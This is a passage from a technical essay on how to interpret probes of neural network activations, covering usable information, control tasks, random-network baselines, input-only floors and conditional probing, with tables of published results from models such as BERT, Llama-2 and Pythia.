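where $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that $f$ gives the correct label. The second term is the lowest expected loss that any member of the family can approach with the input, and the first is the same thing without it. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ contains only linear regressions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, it is R² times the variance of $Y$, up to the choice of units.

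Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase as a network processes its input. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $h_1$ and $h_2$, each 0 or 1, and the label is "true" when they differ. No line can separate the true points from the false ones. If the four possible points are equally common, the best logistic probe gives each a probability of 0.5. Its loss is 1 bit, the same as without the input, so the usable information is 0. Suppose the next layer adds a third coordinate, $h_3 = \max(0, h_1 + h_2 - 1)$, which a single MLP unit can compute. Counting "true" as 1 and "false" as 0, the label now equals $h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3$. A logistic probe can therefore get its loss as close to 0 as we like, so the usable information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information is 1 bit at both layers.

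Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the original text but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Processing the input can make existing information easier to use without adding any, which *Data Checklist* (2024) notes is consistent with the data processing inequality. This also fits Alain and Bengio's finding that probe error fell with depth in image networks.

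*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) points out that estimating usable information takes only two models, one trained with the input and one without. For a logistic probe, the model without the input predicts the class frequencies. But usable information doesn't show whether the network inferred a tag from context or the probe identified the word and looked up its tag. *Conditional probing* (2021) addresses this by measuring usable information beyond what a baseline provides.

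### Control accuracy depends on the activations too

Control tasks are supposed to measure the probe's own capacity to learn. If they did only that, control accuracy would be about the same whatever network the activations came from. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Besides a linear probe and an MLP, they used a prompting probe, which keeps the model frozen and learns a string of 200 vectors to put in front of the text, so that the model itself predicts the tag as its next token. They ran all three on the trained model and on a copy with random weights. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

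| Probe | Trained: real tags | Trained: control tags | Random: real tags | Random: control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Control accuracy fell for every probe when the weights were random, with an especially large drop for prompting. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily a probe can identify words in a particular set of activations, as well as on the probe's capacity.

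Which probe looks best also depends on the baseline. On the trained model, prompting has the lowest selectivity, at 19.8 points compared with 40.8 for the linear probe. But on the random model, prompting barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), which suggests that it learns the least on its own.

Selectivity is a poor way to compare layers or models. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe for part-of-speech tagging was 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4 because control accuracy fell by 6 points. They suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer. If so, the higher selectivity doesn't show that the second layer represents parts of speech any better. Selectivity is easier to interpret when two probes use the same frozen activations, because then only the probe differs. Prompting doesn't meet that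 condition, since its learned vectors change the activations.

A control task only rules out memorised labels, so a probe can be highly selective while relying on something else that correlates with the property. Barez and colleagues, who still present control tasks as a standard baseline in their 2026 survey, write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property, which seems too strong.

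### Control tasks in recent work

A control task needs items that appear in both the training and test data, so that a probe could memorise a label for each one. Words meet this requirement, but they don't suit every variable. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models for a word's inflection (such as plural or past tense) and for its lexeme, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share. Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection but close to zero for lexemes, even in early layers where lexeme accuracy was 0.8 or higher. Li and Subramani take this to mean that the lexeme probes mostly used surface correlations. But a word almost completely determines its lexeme, just as it determines its control label, so we'd expect selectivity near zero even if the network encoded lexemes well.

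Selectivity can also fall below zero or rise above 1. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tracked it across published training checkpoints of two Pythia models. Some of their variables depend on two or three consecutive words, so they assigned control labels to word pairs and triples. Selectivity stayed negative for two grammatical variables, the length of the link between a word and its grammatical parent and the word's depth in the sentence's tree. A label fixed for each word can be easier to predict than one that depends on the whole sentence. For some numerical variables, selectivity exceeded 1, which can happen because held-out R² can be negative. For example, an R² of 0.8 on the real values and −0.3 on the control values gives a selectivity of 1.1.

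Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each question in a visual benchmark a fixed random answer from A to D. It reports selectivity above 25 points at the position where a vision-language model produces its answer, and below 10 points at a position where the model feeds a vector back into itself. But if each question appears only once, memorising answers can't help the probe on held-out questions. The control is then an ordinary label shuffle, and selectivity is roughly accuracy minus chance.

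*Refit the Probe* (2026) used small networks trained on sequence tasks such as matching brackets. Its control swaps each sequence's labels as a block with those of another sequence, which preserves any link between label and position. On the bracket task, control accuracy stayed between 0.2415 and 0.2432, while a probe using only position would score 0.2423. The real probes reached 1.000. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, omits control tasks, arguing that its dataset leaves no link between words and labels for a probe to memorise.

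In a chain of thought, position can play the role of the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* labels an activation a success if copying it into a run without any reasoning makes the model answer correctly. Its origin control gives each position in the chain one random label, which applies to every question. A probe can learn these labels only by working out the position from the activation. The study also uses the shuffle within positions, which keeps each position's real success rate. Averaged over 25 tasks, the AUROCs were:

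| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Shuffle within positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

A probe that could read position perfectly would score close to 1 on the origin control, so these probes read position only roughly. The shuffle within positions is the better noise floor here, and it shows that position explains little of the real score. The averages obscure the Qwen probe's failure on a causal-judgement task, where its AUROC was only 0.524, slightly below its origin control.

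### Should probes be linear?

Control-task experiments mostly favour linear probes. Hewitt and Liang found them the most selective, without any tuning. Li and Subramani found that MLPs were less selective on average, even for lexemes, where they were more accurate.

A more basic reason is that an expressive probe can compute the variable itself. In the Othello network, linear probes did badly on "black" and "white" but well on "mine" and "yours". A piece is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. Colour therefore has the same structure as the label that was true when two coordinates differed, and an MLP can compute it from the piece's owner and the player to move. A successful MLP probe for colour would not show that the network represented colour.

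The main argument against linear probes is that training does not require a network to make variables linearly readable, so a linear probe can miss a variable that the network encodes in some other way. Linear probes are also not necessarily simple. A linear probe for 45 tags on ELMo's 1,024-dimensional activations has 46,080 weights, enough to reach 71.2% accuracy on random tags. Restricting the weight matrix to rank 10 reduces the number of weights to about 10,700.

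Preferring the simplest probe can also give absurd results. *Pareto Probing* compared BERT with one-hot vectors, which encode only the word's identity. On part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, the one-hot vectors gave higher accuracy at every level of probe complexity, as measured by the size of the weight matrix. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy against complexity for many probes, and using harder tasks. Part-of-speech tagging is easy enough that, in English, looking up each word's tag in the training data was 86% accurate. On the harder task of reconstructing a sentence's whole grammatical tree, BERT had a clear advantage. In English, the area under its accuracy–complexity curve was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors.

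Such a plot needs a measure of complexity that works for different kinds of probe. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) uses the number of bits needed to send the probe's parameters. Its probe switches off some of the model's weights instead of adding a large classifier, and Belinkov reports that this probe achieved a better trade-off than an MLP.

Many researchers run an MLP alongside the linear probe. If the two agree, as they largely did in *Refit the Probe*, the choice of probe matters little. A gap between them is harder to interpret. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find each word's grammatical parent, an MLP was 92.3% accurate and a bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words) was 89.0% accurate. They concluded that the bilinear probe could not extract some of the information about sentence structure. But the MLP also did better on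 the control task (93.0% against 82.4%), so part of its advantage may have come from memorising words.

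## How well do probes read an untrained network?

A control task randomises the labels and keeps the trained network. For the untrained-network baseline, researchers instead give the same architecture random weights, run the same inputs through it, and train the same probe on the real labels. A random network hasn't learned anything, so any probe score above chance comes from the input, the architecture and the probe's own training.

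Probes can read an untrained network almost as well as a trained one. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) probed SynFlowNet, a network trained to assemble drug-like molecules, for eleven chemical properties. Probes on a randomly initialised copy did essentially as well on every physicochemical property. On drug-likeness, which the training rewarded, the two networks' scores differed by only 0.005. A shuffled-label control would not have revealed this similarity. Because of it, A S and colleagues don't treat the high scores as evidence that the network learned chemistry.

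### Random weights keep words apart

A transformer starts by looking up a vector for each token. In an untrained model these vectors are random, but a token such as "awful" still gets the same vector every time it appears. In the smaller BERT model the vectors have 768 dimensions. Random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so a linear probe can easily tell them apart.

This is enough to classify many sentences. Suppose we average the token vectors $e_1, \dots, e_n$ of a film review and apply a probe with weights $w$:

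$$w\cdot h = w\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e_i = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (w\cdot e_i).$$

The probe gives each word a score and averages the scores. If the vectors of 768 words are linearly independent, we can choose a weight vector $w$ that gives those words any scores we like, such as −1 for "awful" and +1 for "superb". Later layers of a random transformer add random terms to these vectors, but the residual stream still contains the originals.

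In principle, an untrained network's activations also preserve the full text of the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a standard language model with random weights gives different prompts different final-token activations, with probability one. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their activations is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Some choice of weights separates the two prompts, which rules out the first case, so random weights almost surely separate them too. Gradient descent preserves this property. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), which examines random networks under causal methods, proves a similar result for each layer at initialisation. Neither theorem shows that a linear probe can read the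 text from the activations.

Probes on random language models seem to rely mainly on word identity. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) reports that disturbing a word's context, such as by permuting the sentence, didn't affect probes on random models the way it did probes on trained ones. Learning labels word by word also takes a lot of data. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018), an untrained recurrent network fell far behind trained ones when the probe had fewer training examples. Voita and Titov likewise found a large difference in description length between ELMo and a version with random weights above the embedding layer.

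### XOR from a random layer

Random layers can also make new combinations of features readable. The XOR of two yes-or-no features $a$ and $b$ is true when exactly one of them is true. No line can separate its true cases from its false ones using $a$ and $b$ alone. As we saw earlier, adding one well-chosen MLP unit makes them linearly separable, and a random unit does the same about half the time.

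Take a unit $r = \max(0, ua + vb)$ with random weights $u$ and $v$. If $u$ and $v$ have the same sign, $r$ is just a linear function of $a$ and $b$ on the four possible inputs, and doesn't help. If they have opposite signs, it does. With $u = 1.2$ and $v = -0.5$, a probe that can read $a$, $b$ and $r$ can compute XOR exactly:

| $a$ | $b$ | $r$ | $-3.8a + b + 4r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
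| 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |

With ten random units, the chance that none has weights of opposite sign is 1 in 1,024. But this readout multiplies any noise in $r$ by four, and each unit in a real network also responds to many other features, which act as noise.

A wide layer can average that noise out. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) proves that one sufficiently wide random ReLU layer makes the AND of every pair of features linearly readable, as long as only a few features are active at once. To read "$a$ and $b$", the probe adds up the units whose weights for $a$ and $b$ have the same sign and subtracts the others. The two groups cancel on average when only $a$ is active, but the same-sign group responds more when both features are active. The error shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ for $d$ units, up to logarithmic factors.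 XOR also becomes readable, since it equals $a + b - 2(a \text{ and } b)$.

Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* that two sufficiently wide random ReLU layers will very probably make any two bounded classes linearly separable if there is a gap between them. The width needed can be exponential in the input dimension when the classes lack simple structure. The result doesn't extend to all unbounded classes. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes*, give the example of three parallel strips that run to infinity, with the outer two in one class and the middle one in the other. Far enough along the strips, each random unit is either on for all three or off for all three. The network is linear there, and no linear function can separate the middle strip from the outer two, so random ReLU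 networks of any fixed depth and width fail on this example.

### XORs in trained language models

In a 2024 forum post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Samuel Marks tried to refute the idea that language models make XORs readable even when they have no use for them. Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of true and false statements about cities, half of them negated, and probed layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B at the final full stop. Probes could read whether the statement began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not". They could also read the XOR of the two with near-perfect accuracy, although the model has no obvious use for it. The same happened with texts that ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

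Marks then tested whether random expansion could explain this by shuffling the entries within each of the model's weight matrices. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not", but their accuracy on the XOR didn't exceed 75%. A probe can get 75% just by detecting whether at least one of the two is present, which agrees with the XOR in three of the four cases. Random weights alone weren't enough in this experiment, although Hänni and colleagues suggest their theorem could explain the finding. The theorem assumes few active features and a wide enough layer. Marks's probe had only 2,400 training examples in 5,120 dimensions, so it might have missed a weak XOR signal. One commenter passed artificial data through ten random layers and could read XORs only when the input contained many copies of each feature.

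The post and its comments offer several explanations that depend on training:

- The model computes many useful features that correlate slightly with the XOR, and a probe combines them. Marks found this the most likely explanation.
- The model encodes "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is present, for instance because the two compete for the same attention heads. A consistent difference of this kind is enough for a probe.
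- Early layers compute many combinations in case later layers need them.

A commenter also objected that a shuffled network is a poor test, because a trained model could make XORs readable as a by-product of learning general-purpose representations. That seems right to me, since the test is evidence against random weights as the cause, but not against by-products of training. The finding may also be less general than it first appeared. Another commenter, using a different model and product reviews, got at most 75% on the XOR, and in the small model Pythia-70M, probes beat 75% only at the last layer, at step 16,000 of training.

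Readable XORs could make probes transfer badly. If we train a truth probe only on statements without "not", "true" and "true XOR negated" always agree, so the probe can't distinguish them. If the activations vary equally along both directions, the probe will weight both equally. On negated statements, the XOR signal flips and cancels the truth signal, so accuracy falls to 50%. If the activations instead vary twice as far along the truth direction, a difference-of-means probe also gives that direction twice the weight. This makes the truth signal four times as strong as the XOR signal, and the probe still classifies every negated statement correctly. Marks's plots suggest that activations do vary less along XOR directions. The features "Alice" and "not" showed up in the first three principal components (the directions of greatest variance), while their XOR showed up only from about the sixth.

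### The dead salmon test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tested whether sentiment could be read from a randomly initialised BERT. It ran 300 film-review sentences through the network and averaged the activations over each sentence. Many principal components correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a simple probe scored above chance in cross-validation. The experiment was modelled on a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it hadn't corrected for multiple comparisons.

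A multiple-comparison correction removes those correlations. The harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a random network. For these, the study proposes a formal test. Compute the probe score $T_{\text{obs}}$ on the trained network, then repeat the whole analysis on $B$ random networks to get the scores $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(B)}$. The empirical p-value is

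$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

This is the permutation-test formula with random networks in place of shuffled labels. With $B = 100$, a result is significant at the 5% level if at most four random networks score at least as high as the trained one.

The study applied the test, with 100 random networks each time, to three common probing tasks:

| Task | Model | What the null randomises | Layers above the null |
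|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | all weights | none |
| Part of speech | BERT | all weights | middle layers only |
| Coordinates of places | Pythia-160M | transformer blocks, not embeddings | final layers |

The sentiment probes used 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew in later layers and might have been significant with a larger dataset. But beating random guessing by a wide margin isn't evidence of learning, because the random networks beat it by similar margins.

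For parts of speech, the study used 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as earlier work had found, and only those layers beat the random networks. Their advantage over the random networks was much smaller than their advantage over always guessing the most common tag. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is available from the word alone. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) reports a clearer gap on its linguistic tasks, with probes considerably less accurate on an untrained BERT than on a trained one.

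In the third experiment, probes predicted latitude and longitude from the average activation over a place's name. The trained embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random blocks lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer, and the trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above that null. The gap is so many standard deviations partly because the random networks' scores vary little. If their R² had a standard deviation of 0.004, for example, a gain of 0.1 would equal 25 standard deviations.

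The study concludes that the model eventually encodes space beyond what is in the embeddings. But the null score falls with depth, to 0.38 in the final layers, because random blocks scramble the information they receive. A trained block that passed the embeddings along unchanged would score 0.45 and easily beat the null. The final layers therefore need to score above 0.45 to show that the blocks add spatial information in a form the probe can read.

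### Choosing a null

"Random network" can therefore mean several things, and each version tests a different claim:

| Null | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Did training make the variable easier to read? |
| Trained embeddings, random blocks | Do trained blocks leave it more readable than random ones? |
| The embedding layer itself | Is it more readable than it was before any context came in? |
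| One block reinitialised | Does readability depend on what this block learned? |
| An early checkpoint | Did it become readable after this point in training? |

Suppose a probe has an R² of 0.50 on a late layer, 0.45 on the embedding layer, and 0.10 on a fully random network. Training accounts for a gain of 0.40, but 0.35 of that is already present in the embeddings. Someone who compared the late layer only with the random network might wrongly attribute the gain to the model's later computation.

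Reinitialising one block is the most specific of these tests but the hardest to interpret. Later blocks then receive inputs unlike those they received in training, so a lower probe score at a later layer may come from that disruption.

Probing a model's checkpoints can show when a variable becomes readable, if the baselines are recomputed at each checkpoint. *Learning to Read Out* did this at 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, drawing new control tokens at each one. Redrawing them matters because the paper matched tokens partly on the length of their vectors, which changes during training.

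*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations of the activations as a possible null. This doesn't work for the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe. If we rotate every activation, rotating the probe's weights in the same way gives the same predictions and the same penalty $\lVert w\rVert^2$, so the null would always match the real score. Rotation is more useful for testing claims about individual neurons, because it mixes them together.

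The depth at which a probe scores well can be more informative than its average score across layers. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) probes language models for signs that they have memorised a passage. Its measure, a gap in probe accuracy meant to isolate memorisation, averaged 0.323 over the layers of a trained Pythia-70M and 0.188 in a randomly initialised one, which can't have memorised anything. Architecture alone thus produced about three fifths of the effect. The gap appeared at different depths in the two networks, so the study bases its claims on the deep layers.

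### What beating a random network shows

One objection to these baselines is that they are too easy to beat, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls correcting for random networks "a low bar". Training changes almost everything about a network, so it can make many surface features of a text easier to read along with the variable of interest. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to identify a text's genre from the activations of Mistral-7B. The probes reached F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of up to 0.98 on one dataset and 0.71 on another, and they beat probes trained on a copy of the model with random parameters. This doesn't show that the probes relied on true representations and not on spurious correlations, although the researchers had said before running the comparison that it would. If code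 contains more brackets than stories do, and training makes brackets easier to read, a probe that only counts brackets will also beat the random baseline.

The opposite objection is that the baseline is too strict, because random features can be a real part of a representation. Dirksen and colleagues note that random networks followed by a simple classifier often work surprisingly well, so people use them in place of trained networks to save computation. If a random unit makes an XOR readable, a later layer can learn to use it, just as a probe can. Training may then change that unit very little, in which case the probe's score will barely exceed the baseline even though the network depends on the feature.

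A high probe score on the random network doesn't refute the claim that a variable is linearly readable, because the variable is readable there too. But only the trained network's gain over the random one is evidence that the network learned to represent the variable, and even that gain might come from something else that training made easier to read.

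## How much could be predicted from the input alone?

Even a probe that scores higher than one trained on a random network may rely only on surface features of the input. For example, a probe that predicts the coordinates of places can get close for "Iowa's Dallas County" by detecting the word "Iowa", even if the model has no information about Dallas County. The most direct way to measure how much such cues contribute is to predict the variable from the text alone, without the network.

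Garg builds a general method on this idea. It compares a probe's score with what can be predicted from a simple description of the input and from the whole input.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Call the target variable $T$ and the full input $I$, and let $O$ be a restricted description of that input, such as the spelling of a place's name. The input floor and the ceiling are the highest R² that any predictor could reach from $O$ and from $I$:

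$$\rho_O^2 = 1-\frac{\mathbb E[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1-\frac{\mathbb E[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(T\mid O)$ is the variance left in $T$ once we know $O$, so each formula gives the share of the variance in $T$ that is explained. The headroom is the difference, $\Delta = \rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2$. It can't be negative, because $I$ contains everything in $O$.

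A probe can score below the floor if the network discards part of $O$ or stores it in a form the probe can't read. It is called a floor because only a score above it can show that the activations contain anything about $T$ beyond $O$. The ceiling does limit the probe's expected score, because the network computes its activations from $I$.

The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

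$$U = \frac{R^2-\rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2-\rho_O^2}.$$

An R² of 0.6 gives $U = 0.25$ when the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.9, but $U = 0.91$ when the floor is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.65.

Differences of this size occur in practice. Garg probed scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends on how much a gene's activity varies from cell to cell. The restricted input was sequencing depth, a measure of how thoroughly the machine sampled each cell. The values of $U$ were similar in two datasets, 0.57 and 0.52, although the probe's R² scores of 0.81 and 0.57 make scGPT seem much better on the first. Depth alone gave an R² of 0.60 in the first dataset and 0.13 in the second.

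### Two ways to lose headroom

Suppose we probe a model for a flight's arrival time $T$. The input contains the scheduled time $O$ and a weather report $X$, from which the model can estimate the delay $Z$. Let $T = O + cZ$ and let $X$ equal $Z$ plus noise of variance $s^2$, where $O$, $Z$ and the noise are independent and normally distributed, and $O$ and $Z$ have variance 1. Then

$$\rho_O^2 = \frac{1}{1+c^2}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{c^2}{(1+c^2)(1+s^2)}.$$

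| Case | $c$ | $s^2$ | Floor | Ceiling | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large delays, informative report | 2 | 1/3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Tiny delays, informative report | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Large delays, very noisy report | 2 | 19 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

When delays are tiny, the schedule alone predicts the arrival time, which raises the floor to the level of the ceiling. Garg calls this weak target sensitivity. In weak identification, the report is so noisy that even a perfect model can't infer the delay, so the ceiling drops to the level of the floor.

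Garg proves a general bound for each case. Suppose that $T$ is determined by $O$ and a hidden variable $Z$. If changing $Z$ by one unit changes $T$ by at most $L(O)$, and changing $Z$ by any amount changes $T$ by at most $M$, then

$$\Delta \le \frac{\mathbb E[L(O)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z\mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{M^2\, I(X;Z\mid O)}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(T)},$$

where $I(X;Z\mid O)$ is the mutual information between the evidence and the hidden variable once we know $O$, in nats. Both bounds follow from the fact that headroom measures how much the best prediction of $T$ changes when $X$ arrives. It changes little if $T$ hardly depends on $Z$, or if $X$ says little about $Z$. For the tiny delays in the table, the first bound is 0.038 and the actual headroom is 0.029.

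$U$ is undefined when there is no headroom, because calculating it would require dividing by zero. When there is very little headroom, small errors dominate $U$. If a probe in the tiny-delay case has an R² of 0.975, then $U$ is 0.47, but overestimating that R² by 0.01 raises $U$ to 0.81. In the first case, the same error would change $U$ by less than 0.02.

### When the data get worse, not the representation

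Garg tested the method on small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, which combines several studies of one effect into a single estimate. Each example has 32 studies. Study $i$ reports an estimate $x_i$ and a sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$. The true effect also differs between studies, with a variance $\tau^2$ that the model doesn't receive and has to infer from how widely the estimates spread. The best weight for a study is $1/(\sigma_i^2+\tau^2)$, and the probe's main target is the logarithm of the total weight,

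$$\log S_1 = \log\sum_{i}\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2+\tau^2}.$$

For two studies with sampling variances of 0.1 and 0.4, raising $\tau^2$ from 0 to 0.5 lowers $\log S_1$ from 2.53 to 1.02. If the sampling variances are 2 and 3, the same change lowers it by only 0.20.

The restricted input is the list of sampling variances, and the full input adds the estimates. Because Garg generated the data from known distributions, numerical integration gives the exact floor and ceiling. Garg then tested the trained models on a shifted dataset with noisier studies, in which the median share of a study's variance due to sampling rose from 0.31 to 0.71. For the largest model, the results were:

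| Target and data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe R² | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log S_1$, original | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| $\log S_1$, shifted | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| $\tau^2$, original | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| $\tau^2$, shifted | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.85 |

The raw scores fell by more than a third, but the ceilings fell too, and the probes recovered about the same share of the headroom as before. From the raw scores alone, it would have looked as if the representation broke down on unfamiliar data. The small rises in $U$ are well within the variation between training runs. Most of the lost headroom came from weak identification, since the ceiling for $\log S_1$ fell by 0.35 and the floor rose by only 0.08.

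$U$ stayed stable under the shift, but the model's prediction error rose twelvefold, from 3% above an ideal estimator's error to about twice that estimator's error. The ideal estimator is given $\tau^2$, and Garg didn't compute the lowest error possible without it. The model may therefore have got worse at using what it represents, or the task may have become harder.

### Text baselines for four published claims

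Garg also computed floors for four well-known claims about what language models and game-playing models represent, which requires only the published inputs and labels, not the models. For text, the restricted input consists of counts of short character sequences and, for statements and conversations, counts of words and word pairs as well. Garg trained several kinds of predictor on these features, including linear ones and decision trees, and used whichever did best on validation data.

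Here the floor is instead what a predictor can learn from the text using only the probe's training data, which makes it closer to usable information than to information. A predictor that knew enough geography could do equally well from $O$ and $I$, because a place's name determines its location whether we read it as a string or count its letters. The headroom therefore includes everything the model learned about the world in training. The ceiling is also unknown for text, so Garg sets it to 1.

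Paired values below are for the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. Scores for places are R², and all other scores are accuracies.

| Target | Floor | Probe | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88, 0.91 | 0.70, 0.77 |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80, 0.86 | 0.63, 0.75 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22, 0.36 | −0.17, 0.04 |
| Othello: black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
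| Othello: mine, yours or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth: trained on numbers, tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that Llama-2 represents the coordinates of places it can name. For places worldwide, spelling accounts for about two thirds of the probes' R², but the probes recover most of what spelling misses. For New York City, the smaller model's probe does worse than spelling, and the larger model's score is inside the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models might form a map of the city. The larger model might also just be better at using borough names and numbers in the text.

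They also probed for dates. The smaller model's R² was 0.79 both for when historical figures lived and for when creative works came out. The floor was 0.60 for the figures, which gives a $U$ of 0.46, and 0.16 for the works, which gives a $U$ of 0.75.

When an Othello player traps a line of the opponent's discs, those discs flip to the player's colour. Garg's floor uses features that record who placed each disc and when but ignore all flips, so the headroom is what flipping adds. The linear probe for black and white scores below this floor, but the network may still track flips, because a linear probe can't combine a disc's owner with the player to move. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the linear probe recovers 92% of the headroom, which is strong evidence that the network's activations reflect the flips.

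The value of −0.30 makes the black-and-white probe look somewhat worse than it should, because the floor comes from decision trees and the probe is linear. A linear predictor on the same features scores 0.76. With that score as the floor, the probe is still slightly below it, but $U$ rises to −0.07.

For truth, Garg used the datasets of Marks and Tegmark. On most of them, text features do little better than chance, because you can't tell from the wording whether a statement about an unfamiliar city is true. The exceptions are the two datasets of statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, where the text classifier scores 0.99 and 0.97. It can learn, for example, that "ninety-one is larger than" usually begins a true statement. A good probe score within either of these datasets is therefore very weak evidence that the model represents truth.

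Transfer between datasets is a much better test. A text classifier trained on the two number datasets is at chance on Spanish translations, while the probes reach 0.97. When trained on plain and negated statements about cities, the text classifier scores 0.50 on negated translations, and the probes score 0.96 and 0.99. Simple wording cues can't explain these results, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses the direction.

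Some transfers reverse the wording cue. A text classifier trained on "larger than" gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, because a large first number now makes the statement false. Garg doesn't calculate $U$ when the floor is this far below chance, but the raw scores are still informative. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model got only 7% right, so it probably relied on which number was bigger, much as the text classifier did. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model got 55% right.

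The fourth claim, from Yida Chen and colleagues in 2024, is that Llama-2-Chat represents its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Their most accurate probes scored 0.94 to 0.98. Text classifiers scored 0.92 to 0.98, and each of these probes was within the confidence interval of its floor. Language models generated the conversations by playing users with chosen attributes, so the text reveals the attributes by design. The classifiers also relied partly on the writing model's style, since their scores fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 when they were trained on one model's conversations and tested on another's. These data can't show whether Llama-2-Chat has a model of its user. Testing that would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the user's attributes.

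### Conditional probing

Comparing a probe's score with a separate baseline score penalises a network for discarding information that the baseline includes. Suppose half of all tokens are nouns and half are verbs. For 90% of tokens the word determines the tag, and the other 10% are words like "walk" that are nouns half the time. A baseline classifier that sees only the word gets 95% right. Suppose also that the network's activations reveal the tags of the ambiguous words and nothing else. A probe gets those 10% right and guesses the rest, so its accuracy is 55%. It scores 40 points below the baseline even though the activations contain all the information the baseline is missing.

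*Conditional probing* avoids this by training one probe on the baseline $B$ and another on the baseline together with the activations $H$. It reports

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;H]) - \mathrm{Perf}(B).$$

In the example, the combined probe gets every tag right, so the gain is 5 points.

When separate probes predict parts of speech, ELMo's first layer has 0.20 bits more usable information than the word embeddings, and its second layer has 0.16 bits more. Conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20. The gap between the layers shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so about half of it was information that the word alone provides. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that word identity is harder to read from the second layer. In RoBERTa, a transformer from 2019, information about parts of speech beyond the embeddings also persisted into deeper layers than separate probes had indicated. For sentiment and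 named entities, conditioning did not change the trend.

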